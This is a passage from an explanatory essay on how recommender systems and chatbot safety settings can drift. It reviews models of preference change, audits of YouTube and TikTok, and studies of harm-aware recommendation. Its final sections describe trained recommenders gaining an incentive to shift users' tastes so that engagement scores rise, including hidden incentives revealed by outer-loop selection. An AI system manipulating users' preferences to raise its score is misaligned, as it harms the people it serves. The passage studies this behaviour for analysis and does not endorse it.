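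(5 × 0.40 × 0.2) − (5 × 0.04 × 0.2) = 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36

At that rate, a setting of 3 would pass 6 in nine weeks, even though the rule weights an override and a report of regret equally.

In practice, a looser setting would block fewer requests, so the loosening would slow down. If the two percentages stayed the same, it would stop when the chatbot blocked one request in eleven. The video app in the earlier example had the same ten-to-one imbalance because its designer had written it into the rule. The chatbot's imbalance comes from the user's behavior, so an engineer who inspected the rule would find it fair.

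The numbers also have two possible explanations. She may regret only 4 percent of the answers, in which case the setting was too strict and ought to loosen. Or she may regret 40 percent of them and report one in ten. The chatbot's records would be identical in both cases, so somebody would have to ask her to find out which is true.

Stored information could also make settings drift only toward permissiveness, though this too is conjecture. After a request for a gory story, a chatbot might record in its long-term memory that the user is comfortable with gore, but it would record nothing if the user then went months without asking for any. The system would then collect evidence for loosening its settings and none for tightening them.

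Some designs also give the general standard less weight as they learn more about the user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes a filter that learns how much violence or disrespect each user tolerates from the content they flag. It starts new users with the standard of the wider population, then relies more on the learned profile as they rate more content, giving it full weight at 100 interactions. This makes sense if the profile is accurate, but by then the population's standard no longer corrects a profile that has drifted.

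Even under a fair updating rule, a setting could also become more permissive as users grow more tolerant of strong material. For personal safety settings, this too is a conjecture, and it depends on whether people's preferences change in this way.

There is better evidence that some users have more influence than others. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Le Mens and colleagues trained a model of popularity rankings on real-world data and ran interactive experiments with hundreds of people. Their model reproduced a known pattern in which more extreme users engage more actively. If a ranking rewards engagement, these users have more influence over what everybody sees, which favors extreme content. But this happens through the shared ranking, so one person's feed could become more extreme without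 any change in that person's tastes or setting.

Developers can correct for part of the problem. *WildReward* (2026) describes a method for training on people's reactions in real conversations, in which a language model labels each refusal as justified or false. A refusal counts as justified if the request was for something like violence or sexual content. These labels let developers avoid treating every annoyed reply as a reason to refuse less. However, the labels rely on a general standard for what a chatbot should refuse, and personal settings exist partly to relax that standard.

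### Harm from permitted recommendations

A strict floor does not fully solve the problem either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system that never recommends anything harmful can still make harm more likely through its recommendations.

In each round of their model, the system recommends a few permitted items. An item *v* has the score *e*^(*u*·*v*), where *u* is again the user's profile. The user accepts a recommendation with probability

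*p*(click) = *S* / (*S* + *c*)

where *S* is the total score of the recommended items and *c* measures how readily the user ignores recommendations. A user who ignores them picks something from the whole internet, harmful items included, with chances in proportion to the scores. If harmful items make up a share *h* of the total score, then

*p*(harm) = (1 − *p*(click)) × *h*

Chee and colleagues suppose that the company maximizes *p*(click) − λ · *p*(harm), where λ is the penalty it puts on harm. Substituting the formula for harm turns this into

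*p*(click) × (1 + λ*h*) − λ*h*

If preferences are fixed, recommendations can't change *h*. With *h* = 0.1 and a penalty of λ = 100, the company maximizes 11 × *p*(click) − 10. With no penalty, it maximizes *p*(click). The same recommendations maximize both. Chee and colleagues prove that, with fixed preferences, showing the highest-scoring permitted items is optimal whatever the penalty. A company could therefore add a large penalty for harm, see no change in its recommendations, and wrongly conclude that they were already as safe as possible.

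The result changes when preferences move. After choosing an item *v*, the user has on average the new profile

*u*′ = β*u*₀ + α*v* + (1 − α − β)*u*

The user moves toward the chosen item at rate α and is pulled back toward an inherent profile *u*₀ with strength β, which is unrelated to the softmax parameter. Recommendations now affect *h* because they change how attractive the harmful items are.

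Suppose a user likes a permitted fight compilation slightly more than a comedy clip, and the compilation resembles banned footage of beatings. A system that treats her preferences as fixed picks the compilation. Watching it makes the banned footage more appealing to her, and she may look for it elsewhere. The comedy clip would have drawn almost as many clicks and made the banned footage less appealing.

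Chee and colleagues also use an example with this structure to prove that a natural fix can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. In this fix, the system picks the best recommendations for the current profile, calculates where the profile will settle, and repeats. It can fail because each choice still treats the profile as fixed and so ignores the harm penalty. In their example, the procedure never changes its first choice, so the simple fixed-preference policy fails just as badly.

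They then tested a method that accounts for the movement in preferences when choosing films. The simulation used 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres, with tastes estimated from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drugs. The table compares this method with a policy that assumes fixed preferences.

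| Genre | Harm, fixed | Harm, moving | Clicks, fixed | Clicks, moving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Action | 7.1% | 5.5% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Adventure | 4.8% | 4.1% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Comedy | 6.2% | 4.5% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| Fantasy | 4.0% | 3.4% | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Sci-fi | 5.4% | 3.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

Allowing for movement reduced the chance of harm by about 15 to 31 percent and increased clicks. The paper also reports an improvement of up to 77 percent in the combined objective, but that is relative to random recommendations.

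These gains depend on how easily the simulated users change. Chee and colleagues assumed that choosing an ordinary film moves a user's profile halfway toward it, which seems like a lot for one film. They did not measure this movement in real viewers. When they strengthened the pull toward the inherent profile, their method's advantage shrank.

Their model is also evidence against a permanent ratchet. A user's profile has exactly one resting point under each recommendation policy, wherever it starts, provided the items' and users' profiles meet a condition on their size. In the simulations, every profile converged to its resting point. If the company switched to a safer policy, a user whose profile converges this way should move to the new resting point and keep no trace of the old one. Recommendations can cause harmful drift in this model, but a change of policy can reverse it.

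### What keeps the loop going, and what stops it

Whether a loop runs away depends largely on what happens to interest that is already high. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider a simple rule in which interest μ in an item changes with each showing:

μ′ = (1 + *k*)μ + *b*

If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially away from its balance point. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point. A small difference in how people react to repetition can therefore reverse the outcome. With a starting interest of 0.5 and *b* set to zero, interest reaches about 5.7 after 50 showings if *k* = 0.05, but falls to about 0.04 if *k* = −0.05.

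They also prove a more general version that allows for randomness. Suppose each change in interest is limited in size, and repeated showings push high interest up and low interest down by at least some minimum amount on average. Then, under mild technical conditions, interest goes to one extreme or the other. As in the Facebook model, the extreme can be intense dislike.

When people do react this way, the system's design mainly affects how quickly their interests narrow. In simulations with 100 items, several common algorithms quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Choosing items at random greatly slowed this narrowing but did not stop it. A little randomness could speed it up by uncovering items for which interest grew faster. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) likewise finds that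 algorithms can polarize preferences if they rely more on existing data and explore less.

A growing supply of items can stop the loop, because the system no longer has to show the same items repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked for some algorithms but not for those that always chose the items with the most extreme or fastest-growing interest. It may also help less with sensitive content, because their "items" can be whole categories. If a user's taste for gore in general is growing, new gory clips won't stop it. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) suggests that the kind of variety matters. In its simulations, neutral content reduced radicalization when the system had only a few viewpoints to offer.

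Whether people's inconsistency breaks the loop depends on the kind of inconsistency, as Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) show in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*. When they added random noise to a user's interests, equally likely to push them up or down, the loop slowed but interest still grew without limit.

In another version of the model, expected interest is limited by occasional resets, when the user loses interest and starts afresh, perhaps because something else has come up. With average steps of 0.005, the formula gives an upper limit of about 5 if a full reset happens at one step in 1,000, and about 50 if it happens at one in 10,000. A designer could likewise return an inferred setting to its default from time to time, though that would correct only the estimate.

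Users may also resist on purpose. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. They have to notice the influence to resist it, which is harder when they aren't told that the setting has changed.

Curmei and colleagues argue that researchers should base their assumptions about people on psychology, and they build three models this way. In the first, people come to like whatever they see often, an effect known as mere exposure. Each time an item is shown, the user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward it. If that fraction is 10 percent, 20 showings of the same video cover about 88 percent of the original distance. Another 20 showings of a milder video would bring the user most of the way back.

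The second model is based on operant conditioning, in which people pursue what turns out better than they expected. A system that always shows the favorite item produces cycles in which the user likes it more and more until expectations catch up, then a small disappointment starts a decline that ends in boredom. In the third model, hedonic adaptation, people drift back to a baseline whatever the system shows them.

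Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences stay within limits under any mixture of these three effects, and they criticize earlier models for predicting unlimited interest. A ratchet is still possible within those limits. Under mere exposure, a system that keeps showing one item pulls the user's preferences all the way to it, and that item could be the most extreme thing the floor allows. Curmei and colleagues also did not compare their models with data from a working platform.

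Boredom seems like the most natural check on the drift toward permissiveness, but it could also speed the drift up. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), each showing of an item increases the user's satiation, so repetition becomes less rewarding. A man who has seen too many street fights might switch to cooking videos, which could let the setting come back down, or he might want bloodier fights, which would push it up.

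## The case that users seek extreme content, and what recommender audits show

Models of drift assume that people come to want more of what a system shows them. Another explanation for extreme feeds is that a small minority of people already want extreme material when they arrive on a platform, often through a link from elsewhere. The recommender system finds more of it for people who keep choosing it and shows milder material to those who ignore it. If so, the man with a feed full of street fights already had most of his taste for them when he arrived, and his setting will loosen only until it matches that taste.

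Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, describe the "supply-and-demand" hypothesis that extreme content thrives because some people want it and platforms make it easy to reach those people and earn money from them. If the hypothesis is right, most of what looks like a permissiveness ratchet doesn't meet the second condition, that the system causes at least part of the movement.

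Researchers have tested this mainly with political videos on YouTube and TikTok, and much less with sex or gore. They measured the content delivered, which is indirect evidence of the system's estimate of what the user wants.

### From comment trails to browsing records

The YouTube dispute began with *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), for which Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political groups: the Intellectual Dark Web, the Alt-lite and, most extreme, the Alt-right. They used more than 72 million comments to trace who watched what, and found that users consistently moved from milder to more extreme channels. They also collected over 2 million recommendations in mid-2019 and found that Alt-lite content was easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web.

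Comments can show that people moved, but not why. Someone might have followed a recommendation, a friend's link or their own growing curiosity.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no trend toward more extreme videos within a viewing session. The number of people watching far-right content fell slightly while total watch time rose slightly, so the average viewer watched more of it. Casual viewers may have left while a committed audience stayed, or the remaining viewers may have come to want more. The lack of a trend within sessions doesn't rule out the second possibility, because each session could start with slightly more extreme videos than the last.

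The best evidence that users seek out extreme content comes from *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022). From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable.

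Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched anything from an extremist one. About 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6 percent of participants. Many of these viewers had hostile attitudes well before the study. Most participants had answered questions about sexism in 2018, and the researchers used those answers to predict how much they watched in 2020. The predicted time on alternative channels was 0.4 minutes a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes a week for someone with the highest. Viewing in 2020 can't have caused attitudes measured in 2018, although earlier viewing might have.

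These viewers also favored extreme material among the recommendations YouTube showed them. When someone was watching an extremist video, 54.3 percent of the recommendations on the page led to alternative or extremist channels, but 73.8 percent of the recommendations people followed did. Links from outside YouTube brought in about half of the views on these channels, not much more than the share for ordinary channels, which was about 41 percent.

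Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a recommendation leads someone to more extreme content than they would otherwise see. They applied four conditions in turn.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
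| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions make the count a poor test for a ratchet because they exclude the steps a user takes after the first. If a recommendation leads a man to an extremist channel in August and he subscribes, recommendations that lead him to further extremist channels in September will not count. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, and note that YouTube may already have radicalized the most susceptible people before it changed its recommender in 2019.

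Chen and colleagues' data also show that viewers moved from extremist to alternative videos roughly as often as they moved the other way. Alternative videos came immediately before 3.8 percent of the views on extremist channels, while extremist videos came immediately before only 0.8 percent of the views on alternative channels. They take this as a sign that people rarely move from more to less extreme content, but alternative channels had about six times as many views. As shares of all viewing, moves from alternative to extremist videos made up about 0.019 percent and moves in the other direction about 0.024 percent.

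### The amplification paradox

Studies of users' browsing found little escalation, but sock-puppet audits repeatedly found it. In these audits, researchers run automated accounts with scripted interests and record what a platform shows them. When these accounts blindly followed YouTube's recommendations, they reached increasingly partisan and conspiratorial videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues built a simulation in which both findings hold.

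The model has 600 users, arranged from left to right by their politics, and 600 videos: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 center, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each video has a value, or utility, to each user, and the videos at either extreme have a high value to only a few users.

The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means it suggests what similar people have watched. To score video *j* for user *i*, it finds the ten users *k* whose histories are most like *i*'s and calculates

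score(*i*, *j*) = Σ sim(*i*, *k*) · *s*(*k*, *j*) / Σ sim(*i*, *k*)

Here sim measures how similar two histories are, and *s*(*k*, *j*) is 1 if user *k* has watched video *j* and 0 otherwise. If the ten neighbors are equally similar to the user and eight have watched video *j*, the video scores 0.8. In each round the recommender offers 20 videos the user hasn't seen.

The researchers first let all users choose videos by taste, which gave the system realistic viewing histories. Then they added a new user with one video in their history. In the first simulation, the new user picked at random from the recommendations, as a sock puppet would. Whichever video these users started with, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 percent to 17 percent in 20 steps. Far-right videos make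 up 12.5 percent of the catalog, so the starting share was close to chance.

This is probably because fans of a niche topic have all watched the same few videos. A user who clicks at random and picks a couple of them resembles the fans, so the fans' other favorites get high scores. People who like centrist videos spread their viewing over 200 of them, so each video tends to score lower.

In the second simulation, users chose videos with probability proportional to each video's value to them. Suppose that 3 of the 20 recommended videos are far-right and that a centrist user values each of the other 17 twenty times as much. A user who clicks at random picks a far-right video 15 percent of the time. The centrist picks one with probability 3 / (3 + 340), or less than 1 percent. She almost always picks one of the other videos, so her nearest neighbors in the system are still centrists.

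Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the results with what each user would have watched if they had chosen from the whole catalog by taste. On average, the recommender led users to watch less on the extreme topics than they would have chosen themselves. Even users who started on the far right did not watch more far-right videos than their tastes implied. People who wanted more would have had to find it elsewhere, which fits the subscriptions and outside links that Chen and colleagues found.

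The simulation shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't show how YouTube works. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a single set of parameters and describe the result as something like an existence proof. They also kept each user's tastes fixed, whereas Kalimeris and colleagues let them grow, and neither simulation can show which assumption is right.

Another limit matters for safety settings: the recommender held back extreme videos because they were niche, not because they were extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the same could happen to videos about Japanese carpentry. Sexual clips and street fights may have a much wider audience. If most users find them at least somewhat appealing, this mechanism won't protect anyone from seeing more of them.

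### Bots that replay real people

To find out what YouTube's recommender adds to a real person's viewing, researchers need to know what that person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approximated this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content.

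For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed simple rules, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers scored each video's partisanship and calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the rule's path

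A positive number means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The difference was positive for all three rules, small for centrists, and larger for people who watched more far-right videos. For the top sidebar video, each far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.003 to the difference. Thirty of them would add 0.09, slightly more than the standard deviation of partisanship across videos (0.08). The recommender was therefore steering heavy partisan viewers toward milder material. It did not consistently steer them toward more popular material, so the results support only the second half of the usual claim that recommenders favor popular and mild videos.

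YouTube had been recommending videos to the real users for years before the experiment. If those recommendations had changed what some of them wanted, the calculation would count the change as their own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore have good evidence about what the recommender adds from that point on, but not about how people acquired their tastes.

They also tested whether the system's estimate reverses. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like any moderate user's. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same point, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar recovered just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

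The estimate recovers well, which is evidence against a strong ratchet on the recommender's side of the loop. The lingering homepage recommendations are a weaker form of the problem, since they keep showing far-right videos to someone who is trying to stop watching them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their experiment to measure only the recovery. To show that recommendations move toward far-right content more easily than away from it, researchers would also have to compare the recovery with how many far-right videos it takes to fill the recommendations in the first place.

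These audits used YouTube's desktop site after the platform's 2019 changes and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Their results may not apply to phones, to slower viewing, or to the earlier version of YouTube that critics described.

### Sixteen days on TikTok

TikTok depends more heavily on automatic recommendations. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly for drift, using 68 accounts run for up to 16 days through US internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. The accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos.

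Each account had a scripted interest in climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or US politics. Most accounts took one side, and most also had an interest in cooking, which served as a neutral comparison. On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. After a day's wait, it spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches and skipped everything else after a second or two.

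Pecher and colleagues measured three kinds of drift. Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests, including cooking. Polarization-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarizing topic and cooking. Polarization-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the topic.

The first 32 accounts started by searching for both cooking and a polarizing topic. Videos on these two topics soon made up about 70 percent of their feeds, and almost all of those videos were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the polarizing topic, but this hardly changed their feeds.

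Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, searched only for their polarizing topic but still liked any cooking videos that appeared in their feeds. The results differed greatly by topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | What happened over time |
|---|---:|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none appeared |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few appeared early, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | The number grew at first, but cooking dominated after five days |
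| US politics | 5,117 | The number rose quickly after the first day, then held steady |

Political videos stayed well ahead of cooking, which made up about a quarter of those feeds. So even the topic that did best plateaued.

Accounts that took one side on US politics mostly got videos from that side, with no movement toward either side over time. Flat-earth believers also got mostly videos that agreed with them. The only stance drift appeared in the last four accounts, which liked both sides of US politics equally. Their feeds leaned heavily toward videos opposing conservative politics from the start, and the lean grew slightly over nine days, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means that every video takes that side. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US at the time may explain it, which is hard to rule out with four accounts over nine days.

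These results are evidence against the idea that any interest in a divisive topic will keep growing. But the accounts also liked and bookmarked every cooking video they saw, which gave TikTok an easy alternative to recommend. Most real flat-earthers may not have such a strong second interest. The audit doesn't show how the feed would treat someone who liked only flat-earth videos.

TikTok's policies may also explain part of the pattern. While preparing the searches, the researchers found that TikTok often blocked search terms about climate change. If it also limits such videos in the feed, their absence reflects something like a floor and is weak evidence of how the recommender handles the material above it. Popularity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times.

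The most important limitation is that the three measures count how many videos are about a topic or take a side, but don't rank them by how extreme they are. A feed could stay at 60 percent political videos while those videos became much more extreme, and this audit would record no drift.

### Accounts registered as minors

Several audits have compared accounts that gave different ages, which is the closest researchers have come to testing different safety settings. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) assessed 3,000 videos shown to accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. When the accounts only scrolled on YouTube, the researchers judged 15 percent of the videos shown to the younger accounts harmful, compared with 8.17 percent for the older ones. On TikTok, the figures were 7.83 and 5.67 percent. Most of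 the harmful videos were of low severity, a category that included parody and stand-up comedy.

Eltaher and colleagues also had some accounts scroll in three rounds, searching for ordinary words such as "football" before the second and riskier words such as "fasting" before the third. On YouTube, the share of harmful videos shown to the younger accounts rose from 7 to 10.5 percent over the three rounds, but with only about a hundred videos per account in each round, that could easily be chance. On TikTok, the younger accounts' share rose after the ordinary search, then fell after the riskier one.

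Other audits have found much sharper increases in extreme content. Eltaher and colleagues describe a TikTok experiment in which misogynistic content became four times as common within five days, and an Australian study in which YouTube recommended increasingly radical videos to accounts that liked and followed both mainstream and extreme influencers. Pecher and colleagues report that a 2024 audit by Shin and Jitkajornwanich found that TikTok moved users toward far-right content they had not looked for. These results are strong evidence that recommenders sometimes escalate, though the extent seems to depend on the topic, the platform and what the account does.

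Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, ran ten youth and ten adult accounts in Italy. They estimated that fewer than 10 percent of the videos seen while scrolling were harmful in either group. Searching for risky terms raised the figure to about 28 percent for both groups.

A larger audit, Saffari and Pierri's *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), collected 36,971 videos using accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled, searched for terms such as "blood", "sex" and "casino", then scrolled again. Before the search, 9 to 44 percent of the videos were harmful, depending on the country and age. Among the search results, 35 to 56 percent were harmful. When the accounts scrolled again, the harmful share returned to within a few percentage points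 of its starting level in all 12 combinations of country and age.

Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, not the recommender, was the main route to harmful content, which looks like the essay writer's temporary spike. But their script paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, so the accounts barely watched anything. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found that watching had the strongest effect on what TikTok recommended next. A teenager who searches for "blood" and then watches ten of the results to the end sends a much stronger signal, and Saffari and Pierri's audit doesn't show how quickly her feed would recover.

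Saffari and Pierri separated the content TikTok forbids for everyone from the content it restricts to adults. The age setting seems to have had some effect during scrolling. In Sweden, adult-only content made up 8.6 percent of the videos for 13-year-olds and 24.5 percent for 40-year-olds. The difference disappeared in the search results, where between 24 and 35 percent of what the 13-year-olds got was adult-only. Sexually suggestive videos were the most common type of harmful content for every country and age, which supports the suspicion that sensitive content is often not niche.

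The harm rates in these audits depend heavily on who or what judges the videos. Saffari and Pierri estimated a rate of 27.9 percent for 13-year-olds scrolling in Italy, while Xue and colleagues found under 10 percent for young accounts in the same country. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o read only the videos' descriptions. Saffari and Pierri gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text and eight frames from each video, and its agreement with human raters was still only moderate. A rise from 10 to 28 percent between two audits could therefore come entirely from a change of judge, so comparisons within one audit are safer.

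### What scripted accounts leave out

A scripted account follows the same instructions throughout an audit and has no preferences that content could change. These audits can therefore test how the system estimates what a user wants and what it delivers in response, but not whether the content would change what a person wants.

Replacing simple scripts with AI agents doesn't remove this limit. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, each with a set age, location and political outlook. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The agents' behavior was more varied than a script's, but the researchers kept each persona fixed so that nothing on the platform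 could alter it. They could then change an account's apparent age, for example, and know that any difference in its feed came from X.

Morosini and colleagues found more toxic and polarizing posts in the algorithmic For You feed than in the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. This is evidence of amplification, and a randomized experiment with real users of X also found that ranking by engagement amplified hostile posts. But Morosini and colleagues compared the two feeds over the same period, so their results don't show that the For You feed became harsher over time.

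Measures of amplification depend on the choice of baseline, and a chronological feed can be a misleading one. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute shows this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose posts are equally interesting. The ranking favors some accounts for 50 rounds, and they gain extra followers. When the researchers then measure amplification against a chronological feed, accounts that still get a small unfair boost appear to get less exposure than they should, because the baseline includes the followers they gained from the earlier favoritism.

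The same error could hide a ratchet. If old recommendations led someone to follow dozens of gory accounts, their chronological feed will be gory too, and an algorithmic feed that is only slightly gorier will look harmless. Studies that treat subscriptions as proof of demand have a similar weakness. The chronological baseline can also make the algorithm look worse than it is, if people follow mostly respectable accounts and look for gore by other means.

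Auditors outside a platform also have trouble identifying what causes the patterns they find. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that a skew could come from the pool of candidate posts, the ranking weights, the boost for paying accounts or specially curated content. An inferred safety setting would add another possible cause, and a sock-puppet account shows only the combined result.

The findings may not last, either. Mosnar and colleagues spent five months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits and found that the results had changed considerably after about three years. Choosing a different measure, or slightly different interests for the accounts, could also reverse a conclusion. Account data they requested from TikTok suggested that the platform may have ignored likes and follows in some tests. Pecher and colleagues' accounts also used TikTok's website and relied partly on likes,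 although they watched matching videos in full too.

Within these limits, scripted accounts would be a good way to look for an unfair updating rule, because their tastes stay the same. Researchers could have an account finish violent clips until the app loosened its settings, then skip them until it tightened them again, and compare how many clips each change took. This test would have exposed the lopsided video app, but it would not have detected users slowly losing their distaste for violence.

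None of these audits varied a platform's sensitivity setting while keeping the account's age and behavior the same. Pecher and colleagues varied interests, Morosini and colleagues varied personas and demographic signals, and the audits of minors varied the declared age, which can change several protections at once. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested ways for users to remove unwanted videos, and another audit tested TikTok's user controls. But removing a topic from a feed is different from changing how much sensitive material the platform allows.

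Eltaher and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a content setting, though they didn't set out to. YouTube required a parent to choose a content level for the 13-year-old accounts, ranging from only pre-approved videos to almost everything an adult can see. The researchers chose the loosest level for all of them, to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention. The 15 percent harm rate therefore applies only to YouTube's loosest setting for children, and nobody ran the same accounts on the stricter ones.

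## Do companies and trained systems gain from changing what users want?

Audits with scripted accounts can't show whether anyone gains when a real user's tastes change. If someone does, drift has a cause that could persist even after engineers fix an unfair updating rule. A company may earn more if the change leads users to stay longer or come back more often. Engineers also train recommender systems and chatbots to raise some score, such as the number of clips users finish, and that score may go up when users become easier to please. Researchers say a trained system has an "incentive" to do something if doing it would raise the score, whether or not the system has desires.

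A company's incentives can differ from those of its trained system. A recommender trained to get clicks might steer people toward predictable videos until they get bored and leave, which costs the company money. A company might also profit from a user's growing taste for gore even though its system predicts only the next click, without accounting for how that taste changes.

### Looking one clip ahead or ten

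Suppose a woman finishes 50 percent of the comedy clips an app shows her and 40 percent of the fight clips. Comedy doesn't change her tastes, but each fight clip raises her chance of finishing the next fight clip by 10 percentage points, up to 90 percent. A system that picks the clip she is most likely to finish next will always show comedy, and she will finish an average of five of the first ten clips. If it showed only fights, she would finish an average of 7.5.

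A system trained to maximize the total over ten clips would therefore learn to show her fights. It would score lower at first but more than make up for it once her taste had changed. Over two clips, comedy scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9, and fights score higher only when the total covers at least four clips. The incentive to change her taste therefore depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the training score counts.

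Engineers optimize over long horizons with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the most total reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) report that interest in using this method for recommender systems had risen sharply, with YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work.

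One-step prediction can change people too. If the woman had finished 60 percent of the fight clips at the start, the one-step system would have shown her fights, and her taste for them would have grown. But the system would have made the same choice if her taste had been fixed, so the change would have been a side effect. The drift equations of Kalimeris and colleagues describe such side effects. A long-horizon system can show her fights while she still prefers comedy, because changing her taste raises its score.

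### How a short-sighted system can become far-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that keeping a system short-sighted is a less reliable way to remove the incentive than it seems. They call an incentive "hidden" when a behavior would raise the system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the scoring stays the same.

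The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per round, while always cooperating averages 0. They trained agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so a properly short-sighted agent should always defect.

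Agents with ordinary training nearly always chose not to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score well when the outer loop compares agents. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent was still trained only on its reward from the current round. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced cooperation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, its agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

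Companies may have outer loops of their own. If engineers test several versions of a one-step recommender and keep the one that retains the most users after a month, they are selecting over a month-long horizon. They could truthfully say that the software only predicts the next click, even though their selection favored versions that made users easier to retain.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Some change was built into the simulation, so the relevant measure is how much the outer loop added. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without the loop, those trained with it changed users' interests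 more only when their accuracy was above about 60 percent, and less when it was lower. An incentive like this may therefore have little effect until a system is good enough to exploit it.

The mix of users also changed, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically dominated the simulated platform. A recommender can become more accurate this way without changing anyone's preferences, because the users it predicts badly leave. On a video app, the average user's taste for violence could rise just because squeamish users had left. A company that tracked only the average might mistake this for a permissiveness ratchet.

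Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Polarizing users in order to please them

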